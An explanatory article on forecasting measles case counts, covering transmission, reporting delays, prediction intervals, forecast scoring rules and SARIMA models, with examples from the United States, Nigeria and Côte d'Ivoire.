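# Forecasting Measles Case Counts: Statistical Models, Prediction Intervals and Public Health Planning

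## Measles outbreaks, case counts and forecasts

Measles is an airborne viral disease that causes a high fever followed by a rash. It can lead to pneumonia, brain inflammation and death. A measles forecast estimates how many cases health authorities will report over the coming weeks or months, and preferably indicates how far the true count may fall from that estimate. Most forecasts concern incidence, the number of new cases in a given period such as a week. Health departments use them to plan vaccine supplies and staffing. The need for forecasts has grown since 2025, when US case numbers reached their highest level since the early 1990s.

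### How measles spreads

Measles virus can remain infectious in the air for up to two hours after an infected person has left, according to *Ongoing Measles Transmission in the United States* (2026), a 4 December advisory from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). People are susceptible to measles if neither vaccination nor past infection has made them immune. In a population where everyone is susceptible, one case infects 12 to 18 others on average, several times as many as a case of influenza would. Successive cases in a chain of infection are about 12 days apart.

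Most people today are immune, so the spread of measles from week to week depends on the effective reproduction number, Rt, which is the average number of people infected by one case at a given time, under current immunity and behaviour. If people mix evenly, Rt is roughly the number each case would infect in a fully susceptible population multiplied by the share of people who are susceptible. If each case would infect 15 people in a fully susceptible population and one person in ten is susceptible, Rt is 1.5, and 100 current cases lead to about 760 cases in the fifth generation of infection, 60 days later. With one person in twenty susceptible, Rt is 0.75, and the 100 cases fall to about 24 over the same period. A forecaster who misjudges immunity by five percentage points can therefore predict an epidemic when the virus is about to die out, or the reverse.

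CIDRAP's *US ‘highly likely’ to lose measles elimination status this fall, analysis warns* (2026), from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, describes a letter in *The Lancet* that estimated Rt from US state health departments' case counts between January 2025 and February 2026. Rt was above 1 on 285 of the 376 days studied.

### From regular epidemics to irregular outbreaks

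Births add susceptible people to a population once the antibodies babies receive from their mothers have worn off. Infection permanently removes people from the susceptible group because survivors are immune for life, and vaccination does the same without the illness.

Before the first vaccine arrived in 1963, nearly every child caught measles, and epidemics came in cycles as infections reduced the number of susceptible people and births raised it again. A hypothetical city of 3 million people has 50,000 births a year, and one case there would infect 15 others if everyone were susceptible. Each case infects one other on average (Rt = 1) when a fifteenth of the city, or 200,000 people, is susceptible. If births have raised that number to 250,000, each case infects 1.25 others and an epidemic begins. The epidemic peaks when the number has fallen back to 200,000, but thousands of people are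 still infectious and infect others, so it fades only at around 150,000. Births then take about two years to bring the number back to 250,000.

Children mix more closely during school terms, so measles cases tended to rise while schools were open and fall in the summer holidays. As a result, many large English cities in the 1950s and 1960s had a large epidemic every second year and a small one in between, while places with higher birth rates could have a large epidemic every year. Equations that track the number of susceptible people reproduce these patterns well, and forecasters at the time could learn a good deal about the next year's cases from those of the previous few years.

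The cycle depended on susceptible children, and vaccination made most of them immune. Two doses of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine are 97 percent effective and one dose is 93 percent effective (CDC, 2026). *Measles Update* (Parkinson, 2026) reports that coverage among US kindergartners fell from 95.2 percent in the 2019–2020 school year to 92.4 percent in 2025–2026. If the children outside that 92.4 percent have no immunity, about 10 percent of kindergartners are susceptible, and Rt among children who mixed only with each other would be between 1.2 and 1.9. Even at 95 percent coverage, the usual target, the same calculation gives 0.9 to 1.4.

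These averages also hide the clustering. Unvaccinated people often live near one another, attend the same schools or belong to the same congregation, even in states with high coverage. An outbreak starts when someone brings the virus into such a group, and its size depends on how many susceptible people the group contains and how many similar groups it has contact with. Most US outbreaks involve six people or fewer, usually within a household, as CDC notes. A few become very large. The yearly totals are correspondingly erratic:

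| Year | Measles cases reported in the United States |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 381 |
| 2019 | 1,274 |
| 2020 | 13 |
| 2021 | 49 |
| 2022 | 121 |
| 2023 | 59 |
| 2024 | 285 |
| 2025 | 2,289 |
| 2026, to 3 December | 6,943 |

Cases rose just as unevenly in 2026. The total was 2,465 on 6 August, after 31 weeks, and grew by 4,478 over the next 17 weeks. Cases from outbreaks that began in 2026 rose from 936 to 5,228, accounting for almost all of the increase. One outbreak, which started in April largely within a close-knit community, was still active in 24 states in December, according to CDC.

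### Elimination and the present situation

The United States eliminated measles in 2000 and lost that status on 17 November 2026. *Progress towards measles elimination* (Antoni, Ferrari and colleagues, 2025), a report for the World Health Organization (WHO), defines elimination as at least 12 months without endemic transmission (spread that sustains itself locally) in a defined area, provided that surveillance is good enough to have detected any. Travellers can still bring the virus in and start short outbreaks, as they did in the United States, which had a median of 56 cases a year from 2001 to 2008, according to CDC's *VPD Surveillance Manual*.

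The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), WHO's regional office for the Americas, decides whether countries there hold measles elimination status, with advice from an independent commission. According to PAHO's *Measles and Rubella Elimination Regional Monitoring and Re-Verification Commission*, a country loses the status when a single strain, identical in genotype and lineage, has spread in an unbroken chain for 12 months or more. Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026) reports that the commission concluded this had happened in all three countries and that PAHO withdrew their status. Canada had lost its status a year earlier. A country can regain the status after 12 months without endemic transmission, although Brazil, which lost it in 2019, did not regain it until 2024. Because the test depends on how long a chain of transmission lasts and not on the number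 of cases, a forecast of case counts alone cannot show whether a country will pass.

CDC's total for 2026 was 6,039 confirmed cases on 24 November and 6,943 on 3 December, about three times the figure for all of 2025. CDC listed 12 deaths for the year, while state health departments had counted at least 15, according to Parkinson; officials were still working on a common definition of a measles death. PAHO had confirmed 58,213 cases across the Americas by 13 November, according to 7 News Belize's *PAHO Revokes Measles-Elimination Status for US, Mexico, and Bolivia Amid Regional Surge* (2026), compared with 14,891 in 2025 (PAHO, 2026).

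Worldwide, however, WHO estimates that measles cases fell from 37.8 million in 2000 to 9.8 million in 2025, according to *Measles is making a comeback in some countries*, from Gavi, the international vaccine alliance. Deaths fell by 91 percent over the same period, to about 72,000, according to WHO's *Historic low in measles deaths, but immunization gaps threaten progress* (2026).

### From one infection to a published count

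Every case in a measles count began as an infection some weeks earlier. A child who breathes in the virus on 2 November, for example, might develop a fever and cough on 12 November and a rash on 15 November, 13 days after exposure. CDC puts the usual interval between exposure and rash at 10 to 14 days, with a range of 7 to 21. The child would be contagious from four days before the rash until four days after it, or from 11 to 19 November, and so could infect others for a day before the fever began.

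The parents see a doctor on 17 November. Doctors must report a suspected case to the local health authority, which then has to notify CDC within 24 hours, according to Healio, a medical publisher. The doctor also takes samples, which a laboratory tests for the virus or for antibodies that the body makes early in an infection. A case is confirmed if the test is positive, or if the illness fits the clinical description and the person has a known link to a confirmed case. CDC's 1996 case definition already included the second rule. If the illness fits the description but there is no positive test or known link, the case is probable.

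In this example, the laboratory finishes on the afternoon of Thursday 19 November, and the state sends CDC the confirmation the next day. CDC's public total normally covers the confirmed cases that states have notified by noon on Thursday, so this case misses that week's update. Because of Thanksgiving, the next cut-off was early, on Tuesday 24 November, and CDC published the new total on the 25th. The child enters the national count 23 days after infection and 10 days after the rash. By then, anyone the child infected has developed a rash or will probably develop one within days. The delays at the clinic and the laboratory are invented, and real ones vary widely.

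A week's cases can be counted in two ways. CDC charts cases by the date of rash onset, which places this child in the week of 15 to 21 November. News reports usually subtract last week's total from this week's, which places the child in the week of the report. Holidays badly distort this second count. The total rose by only 201 in the shortened week before Thanksgiving, then by 904 in the next nine days. Together, the two updates added 1,105 cases in about two weeks, or about 550 a week, compared with the 426 that Parkinson gives for the week before them. Cases were rising, but much less abruptly than the jump from 201 to 904 suggests.

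Even a count by rash onset is incomplete, for several reasons:

- **Late reports.** The US total for 2025 was 2,267 in CIDRAP's *US measles cases soar to 588 so far this year* (2026), published when January's cases were in. It was 2,281 by 27 February, according to The Washington Times (2026), and had reached 2,289 by August. The most recent weeks of any series are the least complete.
- **Cases without a final classification.** States send CDC both probable and confirmed cases, as CDC's *For Public Health Professionals* explains, but the public total contains only the confirmed ones. Elsewhere the backlog can last for months. PAHO's *Cases pending final classification for measles and rubella, 2021-2025* (2026) lists 716 possible cases from 2025 that countries had still not classified by August 2026.
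- **Infections that nobody diagnoses.** Some patients never see a doctor, and some doctors do not recognise measles. For the Americas in 2025, WHO's estimate of 73,000 infections is nearly five times the number of confirmed cases. The estimate comes from a model and is itself uncertain, but Antoni and colleagues use modelling for just this reason: routine surveillance often captures only a fraction of the disease.

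Undiagnosed infections have a limited effect on the accuracy of a forecast of reported cases as long as the share of infections that are diagnosed stays constant. If a publicity campaign leads more people to get tested, or an outbreak moves into a community that avoids doctors, that share changes, and reported cases and infections can move in opposite directions.

### Forecasts, nowcasts and scenario projections

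A point forecast is a single predicted number. CIDRAP's article on the first 588 cases of 2026 gave a simple one, that the year would end with more than 7,000 cases if 588 occurred every month. The total in early December was close to that, but there had been only 2,465 cases by 6 August, when an even pace would have produced about 4,200. The article warned that the rate could ebb and flow, but a point forecast does not include a range to show by how much.

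A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to possible future case counts. For example, a forecast for one week might give a 10 percent chance of fewer than 300 cases, a 50 percent chance of fewer than 450 and a 10 percent chance of more than 900. These invented figures extend further above 450 than below it because a count cannot fall below zero, but an outbreak can double or triple.

Forecasters often condense such a forecast into a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the future count with a stated probability, such as 95 percent. If that probability is right, about 95 of every 100 such intervals will contain the actual count. A prediction interval is wider than a confidence interval for the average because it must also allow for chance in the count itself. Even if the average for next week were known to be exactly 100 cases and cases occurred independently, the actual count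 would fall outside the range from 80 to 120 about one time in 25. Measles cases do not occur independently, since one infectious child can account for a dozen of them, so a realistic interval must be wider.

The forecast horizon is the time between the last available data and the date being forecast. With data up to 3 December, a forecast for 17 December has a horizon of two weeks. Many of the people who will develop a rash within that time are already infected. At a horizon of three months, the forecast is more uncertain because some of the outbreaks that will contribute to the count may not have started.

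A nowcast estimates what recent counts will be once late reports arrive. On 25 November, a nowcast for the week of 15 to 21 November would estimate how many people developed a rash that week, including those whose test results had not yet reached CDC. Forecasters often need a nowcast before they can forecast, because a model that treats the incomplete counts for the final weeks as complete will show a false decline.

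A scenario projection estimates what would happen under stated assumptions, such as a vaccination campaign that reaches half of a town's unvaccinated children within a month. It does not predict that the campaign will take place. If the projection is 90 cases but the town vaccinates nobody and has 400, the projection may still have been sound, whereas a forecast of 90 would have been wrong. CDC is developing models to show how outbreaks could spread in the United States and which communities are at highest risk. Their purpose is projection rather than forecasting, so that a health department can compare possible responses before choosing one.

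## How to tell whether a prediction interval can be trusted

A single miss proves little about a 95 percent prediction interval, because even a perfect forecaster's intervals would miss one time in 20. Forecasters therefore run a method on many past weeks and compare each interval with the count that followed. The result depends on which measure they choose, which data the method had, and whether the weeks in the test are independent.

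### Intervals for counts and for averages

A confidence interval for an average narrows as data accumulate, but a prediction interval cannot become narrower than the week-to-week variation in counts allows. The difference is large for measles because its counts are overdispersed: they vary more than a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent events, allows. Kowal (2019), in *Integer-Valued Functional Data Analysis for Measles Forecasting*, models weekly cases in Texas with a negative binomial distribution, which has an extra parameter, r, for this purpose. If the average is μ, then

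variance = μ + μ²/r

and a smaller r means more overdispersion.

If cases average 100 a week and r is 5, a value within the range Kowal estimated for Texas, the standard deviation is 46 cases, compared with 10 under a Poisson distribution. With 52 independent weeks of data, a 95 percent confidence interval for the average runs from about 88 to 112, while a 95 percent prediction interval for next week's count runs from about 30 to 210. Ten more years of data would narrow the confidence interval to about 96 to 104 but barely change the prediction interval. Anyone who used the 88 to 112 interval as a forecast would be wrong about four weeks in five.

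Authors do not always distinguish the terms "prediction interval" and "confidence interval". *Deep Generative Spatiotemporal Engression for Probabilistic Forecasting of Epidemics* (2026) uses "confidence interval" for its prediction intervals when it defines coverage, and Bayesian papers often use "credible interval" for either kind. In a Bayesian model, an interval for a future count should come from the posterior predictive distribution, which combines uncertainty about the model's parameters with chance variation in the count.

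### Calibration and sharpness

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. For intervals, the usual check is coverage, the share of observed counts that fell inside:

coverage = number of forecasts with l ≤ y ≤ u ÷ number of forecasts

Here l and u are the lower and upper ends of the interval and y is the observed count. If 95 percent intervals cover only 80 percent of counts, the method is overconfident. Coverage can also be too high. In *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), 95 percent intervals for the next 28 days contained 99.6 percent of the influenza data and 98.2 percent of the data for RSV, another respiratory virus. The paper concludes that its model was too cautious.

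Sharpness is how narrow the intervals are. It matters because anyone can raise coverage by widening the intervals. For example, an interval from zero to the country's population will always contain the case count. *Deep Generative Spatiotemporal Engression* reports that one model's intervals covered 100 percent of a Belgian data set but were too wide to guide policy. Sharpness alone is not enough either, since a forecast of 400 to 401 cases is very sharp but nearly always wrong.

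Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, proposed looking for the sharpest forecasts among those that are calibrated. They showed why with a simulation. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew a random number to represent current conditions and then an outcome scattered around it. An ideal forecaster used the current conditions and the correct amount of scatter. A second forecaster ignored current conditions and gave the same long-run distribution every time. The two forecasters' 90 percent intervals covered 90.0 and 90.7 percent of outcomes, so coverage could not separate them, but the second forecaster's intervals were 41 percent wider.

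Another forecaster in the simulation gave a faulty forecast in every round, picked at random from one that was too high, one that was too low and one that was too spread out. The faults cancelled out, and its intervals covered 89.5 percent of outcomes.

### Scoring an interval

The interval score puts width and misses into one number, and lower is better. For an interval with a stated probability of 1 − α, it is

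interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which y falls outside the interval)

and the second term is zero if the count falls inside. At 95 percent, α is 0.05, so each case outside costs 40 points.

Suppose that interval A runs from 200 to 743 and interval B from 0 to 1,751, both at 95 percent. Their widths, 543 and 1,751, are the medians that Kowal reports for two models of measles in Texas before the vaccine, but the endpoints are invented. If 500 cases occur, both intervals contain the count, and each interval's score equals its width. If 800 occur, A misses by 57 and its score rises to 543 + 40 × 57 = 2,823, while B's stays at 1,751. A has the lower, better score for any count from 170 to 773, which extends 30 cases beyond each of its endpoints.

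With a multiplier of 40, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the 95 percent interval they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. Raising the upper end by one case always adds 1 point, but it removes 40 points whenever the count is higher still. This improves the expected score only if the chance of a higher count exceeds one in 40, or 2.5 percent, which is the share that a central 95 percent interval should leave above it. The same reasoning applies to the lower end.

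However, a method can have a lower interval score than another and still be poorly calibrated. If half of all weeks had 500 cases and half had 800, A would average 1,683 and beat B, even though it would cover only half of the counts. An interval from 500 to 800 would beat both with a score of 300. The score ranks the methods being compared, but coverage is still needed to show whether the best-scoring method's 95 percent intervals contain about 95 percent of the counts.

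### Scoring the whole forecast

One interval leaves out most of a probabilistic forecast. The weighted interval score (WIS) uses several intervals and the median, m:

WIS = [½ × |y − m| + sum of (αₖ/2) × (interval score of interval k)] ÷ (K + ½)

K is the number of intervals, and αₖ is the α of interval k. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) explained the WIS for the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many research teams. The Hub used 11 intervals, at 98, 95 and 90 percent and then every 10 points down to 10 percent. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) still uses the same 11, and *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting from wastewater data, calls the WIS the field's de facto standard.

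As an example with two intervals, suppose forecast A has a median of 430 and a 50 percent interval from 330 to 540, in addition to its 95 percent interval. If 500 cases occur, the median is off by 70, and the two intervals score 210 and 543. The WIS is (½ × 70 + 0.25 × 210 + 0.025 × 543) ÷ 2.5, or about 40. If 800 cases occur, it is about 227. Forecast B, with a median of 600 and a 50 percent interval from 350 to 900, scores about 93 if 500 cases occur and 113 if 800 occur. These scores are in cases, and for a point forecast the WIS is the absolute error. Because the weight αₖ/2 cancels the multiplier 2/αₖ, the penalty for a miss adds only the distance between the outcome and the interval to the sum before the final division.

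The WIS can also be split into penalties for width, for forecasts that were too high and for forecasts that were too low. Bracher and colleagues did this for two models that forecast influenza one week ahead in the 2016–2017 season. The first model's 80 percent intervals covered 88 percent of observations, and the second's covered 100 percent. The first was closer to the target coverage, but the second had the better WIS (0.25 against 0.35 percentage points of doctor visits) because their average widths were similar and the first incurred larger penalties for its misses.

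For a forecast that gives a probability for every possible count, the corresponding measure is the ranked probability score:

RPS = sum over k = 0, 1, 2, … of (P(count ≤ k) − 1 if y ≤ k, or − 0 if y > k)²

The ranked probability score takes the probability the forecast gave to a count no higher than each threshold k, subtracts 1 if the count was that low and 0 if it wasn't, and adds up the squared differences. Lower scores are better. Suppose a county's forecast for next week is a 60 percent chance of no cases, 30 percent of one case and 10 percent of two. The cumulative probabilities are 0.6, 0.9 and 1. If no cases occur, the score is 0.4² + 0.1² = 0.17. If two occur, it is 0.6² + 0.9² = 1.17. When the stated probabilities are right, the average score is 0.33, compared with 0.5 for a forecast that treats zero cases as certain. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) replaces the sum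 with an integral, and the weighted interval score (WIS) approximates it.

When measles is rare, high coverage does not show that a forecast is too cautious. In the same county, the central 50 percent interval runs from 0 to 1 and contains the true count 90 percent of the time, because counts are whole numbers.

An older alternative, the logarithmic score, is the logarithm of the probability given to the count that occurred, so higher is better. It gives no credit for probability placed on nearby counts. Bracher and colleagues compared two negative binomial forecasts, one with an average of 60 and a sharper one with an average of 80, when the actual count was 190. The logarithmic score was slightly better for the first forecast because its long upper tail gave 190 a higher probability. The WIS was better for the second, at 87.8 compared with 103.9 for the first, because most of the second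 forecast's distribution lay closer to 190. The second forecast would have been more useful to a hospital planning beds, since its 95th percentile was 128 rather than 118. The logarithmic score also becomes negative infinity if a forecast gives zero probability to the count that occurs. Organisers of an influenza forecasting challenge prevented this by setting −10 as the lowest possible score, but the score was then no longer proper.

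### The probability integral transform histogram

A probability integral transform (PIT) histogram shows where calibration fails, which a single score cannot. For each past forecast, the analyst finds the probability that the forecast assigned to counts at or below the observed count. If a forecast gave a 30 percent chance of 400 cases or fewer and 400 occurred, the PIT value is 0.3. Calibrated forecasts produce values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the bars have roughly equal heights.

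A U shape means that too many counts fell in the extremes and the distributions were too narrow. A hump in the middle means that they were too wide. If forecasts usually run too high, the values pile up on the left, and if they run too low, on the right. (Bracher and colleagues' text has these two directions reversed.)

The histogram needs a correction when counts are small. If the forecast gave zero cases a 60 percent chance and zero occurred, that week could equally well be placed anywhere from 0 to 0.6, so one common method spreads it evenly over that range. Even with this correction, bad forecasts can produce a flat histogram. In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, all four forecasters had flat histograms, including the one who was wrong in every round.

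### Scoring on a log scale

Scores measured in cases give most weight to large outbreaks. Bracher and colleagues defend this, arguing that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur should receive a larger penalty than forecasting 2 when 4 occur. In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (2023), Bosse, Abbott and colleagues argue that epidemics grow by multiplication and that forecasters should also score the logarithms of the counts. On that scale, a forecast of half the true number receives the same penalty whether the true number is 4 or 400.

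Scoring on the log scale also penalizes overestimating the growth rate as much as underestimating it by the same amount. If 400 cases occur, forecasts of 200 and 800 are both wrong by a factor of two, but their errors in cases are 200 and 400. A score based on case counts therefore penalizes underestimates of growth less. On the log scale, both errors are 0.69, which is the error in the average growth rate multiplied by the length of the forecast.

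Bosse and colleagues scored COVID-19 forecasts from seven models for 32 European locations on both scales. The models' average rankings differed between the scales, although an ensemble that combined many forecasts stayed first. Forecasts that missed a downturn after a peak scored badly in cases, and those that missed the start of an upswing scored badly on the log scale. Both kinds of error matter for measles. Weekly US cases in late November 2026 were about seven times the average up to early August, so a score in cases would be a poor measure of which forecasters had predicted the increase.

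Zero has no logarithm, so analysts usually add 1 to every count and forecast before taking logarithms. Intervals are easy to convert, because the logarithm of an interval's upper end is the upper end on the log scale. The review *Forecasting* (2020) explains that the same does not hold for averages. Analysts must convert the counts and forecasts before scoring, because Bosse and colleagues found in a simulation that taking logarithms of finished scores rewarded overconfident models.

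The number added can decide the result. The table gives the interval scores of A and B when 800 cases occur:

| Scale | Interval A (200 to 743) | Interval B (0 to 1,751) |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 2,823 | 1,751 |
| Log of cases + 1 | 4.26 | 7.47 |
| Log of cases + 10 | 4.20 | 5.17 |
| Log of cases + 100 | 3.65 | 2.92 |

B scores better when the scores are calculated in cases. When they are calculated on logarithms of the counts, B scores much worse if 1 is added to each count first, because an interval that starts at zero is then very wide in relative terms, but it scores better if 100 is added. Analysts should therefore choose the number to add before they see the scores, and it is sensible to publish results in cases as well.

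### Designing an honest test

A retrospective test forecasts past periods as if their outcomes were unknown. Lauer, Brown and Reich (2020), in *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health*, give the basic rule that forecasts should be scored only on observations not used to fit the model. Kowal's Texas test follows this rule by refitting the model for each year. For example, it forecasts weeks 10 to 52 of 1958 using data from 1928 to 1957 and the first nine weeks of 1958.

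The test must also use the data as they stood when the forecast was made, with late reports still missing. Using the completed figures makes the task easier than it was. Dudley and Magdaleno (2026), in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, avoided this by using archived copies of CDC's weekly measles updates. A database with one figure per week, like the one Kowal used, cannot reproduce the gaps left by late reports.

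A score means little without a simple baseline to compare it with. For a seasonal disease, one baseline is the average rate for the same calendar week in earlier years, multiplied by the current population. Another is last year's rate for that week. Kowal includes both. After vaccination began, the average was the worst method because it still included pre-vaccination epidemics, so beating only an outdated baseline is little evidence that a model is good. US totals now vary so much from year to year that a seasonal average would be a weak baseline.

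Dudley and Magdaleno compared an ARIMA model, a standard method that extrapolates from recent counts and forecast errors, with prices on the betting site Polymarket. The model scored better in every month from January to April 2026, and its logarithmic score was about 34 percent better on average. The bettors had an advantage, because prices could respond to news that arrived after the model had made its forecast. The comparison covers only four months of one national epidemic.

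Results should be reported separately for each forecast horizon. If 95 percent intervals cover 99 percent of counts one week ahead and 91 percent four weeks ahead, pooling equal numbers of each gives exactly 95 percent and hides both errors. *EPI-SST* (2026), which tests a neural network for epidemic forecasting, keeps its horizons separate for this reason. Averaging scores across horizons can also mislead, because the larger errors at long horizons can dominate the average. In Kowal's design, every forecast for a year starts from week 9. Week 12 is therefore always three weeks ahead and week 40 always 31 weeks ahead, so the test cannot separate the effect of the horizon from that of the season.

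Forecasts that people act on are harder to judge. Lauer and colleagues point out that an outbreak forecast will look wrong if it prompts a campaign that prevents the outbreak.

### Why pooled coverage misleads

Kowal's pre-vaccine test covers 43 weeks in each of 14 years, or 602 forecast weeks. Misses tend to cluster within a year, because case counts in an epidemic are related from week to week and all 43 forecasts start from the same data. A model that underestimates an epidemic in March is likely to miss for many weeks in a row. The measured coverage of a perfectly calibrated 95 percent interval can therefore differ from 95 percent by more than the 1.7 percentage points that would be the usual limit if the 602 weeks were independent tests.

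A formula from survey sampling shows how much this matters. If misses in the same year have a correlation of ρ, then N weeks in groups of m are worth about

N ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent weeks. Even with a modest ρ of 0.2, the 602 weeks are worth about 64, and the margin grows to about 5 points. If each year's intervals succeeded or failed together, there would be 14 tests and a margin of about 11 points. Coverage of 90 percent would then be no evidence against the model, and coverage of 96 percent would be little evidence for it.

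Some published margins measure only how much a model's results vary when it is rerun on the same data. *Deep Generative Spatiotemporal Engression* reports coverage of 0.94 for one model, with a standard deviation of 0.01 across 50 runs on the same test data. That small deviation doesn't indicate how well the model would do in another epidemic.

A method can also have high average coverage but miss often when cases peak. Suppose its intervals miss in 24 of the 602 weeks, for coverage of 96 percent. Cases in Texas peaked between about weeks 10 and 20 of the year, and 154 of the forecast weeks fall in that period. If all 24 misses did too, coverage would be 84 percent at the peak and 100 percent for the rest of the year. Quiet weeks are common and easy to cover, but respiratory disease forecasts tend to be worst near the peak, according to the New Zealand paper.

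To check coverage, it is better to group weeks by something known when the forecast was made, such as the calendar week or whether cases had been rising, than to pick out weeks that turned out to have high counts. Weeks selected for high counts are more likely to have counts above the upper end of the interval, so even a calibrated method will seem to fail. *EpiFlow* calculates coverage separately for each date, as the share of locations whose intervals contained the count, which reveals any week when the method failed everywhere.

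The same dependence affects comparisons between methods. Bracher and colleagues note that the most common significance test for forecasts has no widely accepted extension to several locations with related results. A rougher check is to treat each epidemic year as one result and count how often a method beats the baseline. If the years were independent, a method no better than the baseline would beat it in 11 or more of 14 years about 3 percent of the time.

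## Seasonal time-series models and count regressions

The simplest forecasting methods use only past case counts. They estimate the usual seasonal pattern and how strongly each count depends on the one before, then extend both into the future. A forecaster can fit them in minutes because they need no estimate of how many people are susceptible, but without that estimate they cannot anticipate an epidemic caused by a change in immunity.

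### Seasonal baselines

The two usual seasonal baselines are last year's value for the same week, known as the seasonal naive forecast, and the average for that week over earlier years. The seasonal naive forecast adapts quickly to a lasting change but repeats any unusual year in full. The average is steadier but slower to adapt.

A forecaster can build a 95% prediction interval by calculating the errors the baseline would have made in earlier years and adding their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles to the new forecast.

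Both baselines, the previous year's total and the average of earlier years, predict recent US totals poorly. The 2025 total was a third of the 2026 count up to 3 December, and the average for 2018 to 2025 was about a twelfth of it. For 2020, the previous year's total would have been nearly 100 times too high.

Simple methods sometimes forecast better than elaborate ones. In *EpiCastBench* (2026), which compared forecasting methods on many epidemic data sets, a naive forecast had a lower error on US measles than 11 of the 14 other models, including several neural networks.

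### SARIMA term by term

Forecasters write a seasonal autoregressive integrated moving average (SARIMA) model as SARIMA(p,d,q)(P,D,Q)ₛ. Here p, d and q are the autoregressive, differencing and moving-average orders, P, D and Q are their seasonal equivalents, and s is the number of periods in a seasonal cycle. *Modelling of Infectious Diseases for Providing Signal of Epidemics* fits a SARIMA(3,1,0)(0,1,1)₁₂ model to monthly measles cases in Bangladesh from January 2000 to August 2007.

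The two middle numbers, d and D, refer to differencing, which removes trends and repeating seasonal patterns. With D = 1, the analyst subtracts the count for the same month a year earlier. With d = 1, the analyst then subtracts the previous month's result:

wₜ = (yₜ − yₜ₋₁₂) − (yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₁₃)

Suppose August had 300 cases this year and 200 last year, and September had 150 last year. If w is zero, the forecast for this September is 250, because the model adds August's year-on-year increase of 100 to last September's 150.

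The remaining terms predict w:

wₜ = φ₁wₜ₋₁ + φ₂wₜ₋₂ + φ₃wₜ₋₃ + εₜ + Θεₜ₋₁₂

The three φ terms are the autoregressive part (p = 3), which carries over some of the last three months' changes. The error εₜ is the part of the month's count that the model could not predict. The Θ term (Q = 1) adjusts for the error from a year earlier. If last September's count was 80 above its forecast and Θ is −0.6, the model subtracts 48 from this September's forecast, so only part of last September's unexpected rise carries over. A q term would adjust for last month's error, and a P term would use the value of w from a year ago. With seasonal differencing only and none of these terms, SARIMA is the seasonal naive forecast.

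Analysts choose the numbers of terms from the correlations between months, or let software search for the combination that best balances fit and simplicity. The ARIMA model that Dudley and Magdaleno compared with betting prices came from such a search. The Bangladesh analysis kept the last two years of data, September 2007 to August 2009, for validation.

### Normal errors and small counts

SARIMA, as usually defined, assumes that the errors have a mean of zero and a constant variance. *Linear and non-linear combination forecasting model of varicella incidence in Chongqing*, a paper on chickenpox, gives this definition. To calculate prediction intervals, forecasters usually also assume that the errors are normally distributed. A 95 percent interval is then the forecast plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of the forecast error.

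If a model with normal errors forecasts 3 cases with a standard deviation of 3, the 95% prediction interval runs from about −3 to 9. Cutting it off at zero removes the impossible values, but real counts still have a longer upper tail than a normal distribution. Assuming constant variance is a bigger problem. If the standard deviation is 50 cases, averaged over quiet and epidemic weeks, the interval extends 98 cases on either side of the forecast, whether the forecast is 5 or 500. It is far too wide in quiet weeks and probably too narrow in an epidemic.

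A common fix is to fit the model to the square roots or logarithms of the counts and convert the ends of the interval back. The choice between them depends on how the variance grows with the average. If the variance equals the average, as it does for independent cases, the square root has a standard deviation of about 0.5 at all but the smallest averages. A 95 percent interval is then about 1 to 9 cases around a forecast of 4, and 457 to 545 around a forecast of 500. If the standard deviation grows in proportion to the average, as it roughly does in large measles outbreaks, the logarithm has a constant standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 0.4, the 95 percent interval runs from the forecast divided by 2.2 to the forecast multiplied by 2.2.

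The centre of a log-scale forecast converts back to the median count, not the average. With a log-scale standard deviation of 0.4, the average is about 8 percent higher than the median, so a planner who adds up 12 weekly medians will tend to underestimate the total.

Transforming the counts does not help when most of them are zero, because the zeros all become the same value. *A zero-inflated endemic-epidemic model with an application to measles time series* (Lu and Meyer, 2022) analyses two-week counts from the 16 German states between 2005 and 2018. In Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania, 340 of the 364 counts were zero.

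### National forecasts for Nigeria, Côte d'Ivoire and Pakistan

Nigeria has many more cases, with 203,587 laboratory-confirmed from 2011 to 2022, and a regular season that peaks between January and March. A SARIMA(3,0,1)(1,1,1)₁₂ model fitted to the monthly rates had a mean absolute error of 3.2 cases per million people in 2023, compared with a long-run average rate of 7.5 per million. All 12 observed rates fell inside the 95 percent prediction intervals, but every interval included zero. Twelve months also provide only weak evidence of 95 percent coverage, because if months were independent, intervals with a true coverage of 85 percent would contain all 12 values about one time in seven. The test did not include a seasonal baseline, so it cannot show whether SARIMA was more accurate than repeating the 2022 rates.

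In *Prediction of measles elimination in Côte d'Ivoire by 2030*, Ekra, Guehi and colleagues (2026) grouped 9,738 confirmed cases from 2010 to 2024 into half-years, which left only 30 data points. Their SARIMA(1,1,2)(0,1,1)₂ model has an extra term that adds 608 cases per half-year from the second half of 2020, when they found a break in the series. The term improved the fit, reducing the root mean squared error (a measure of typical error that gives large misses more weight) from 290 to 170 cases. In cross-validation, however, the model's errors were larger than those of the baseline forecast (Theil's U was 1.28, and values above 1 mean the baseline was more accurate). Ekra and colleagues kept the model because it represents the 2020 break explicitly.

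They forecast 1,675 cases for 2025 (95 percent interval 1,085 to 2,264) and 1,662 for 2030 (554 to 2,770). Both intervals are symmetric, as expected with normal errors, and the 2030 interval is wider because errors accumulate in a differenced model. The only check on the intervals used the four half-yearly counts from 2023 and 2024. All four fell inside, but that would happen about 41 percent of the time even if the intervals' true coverage were only 80 percent.

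A separate model for children up to the age of 15 forecasts 2,226 cases in 2030, more than the forecast for the whole population. The two SARIMA models were fitted separately, so the forecast for children can exceed the total.

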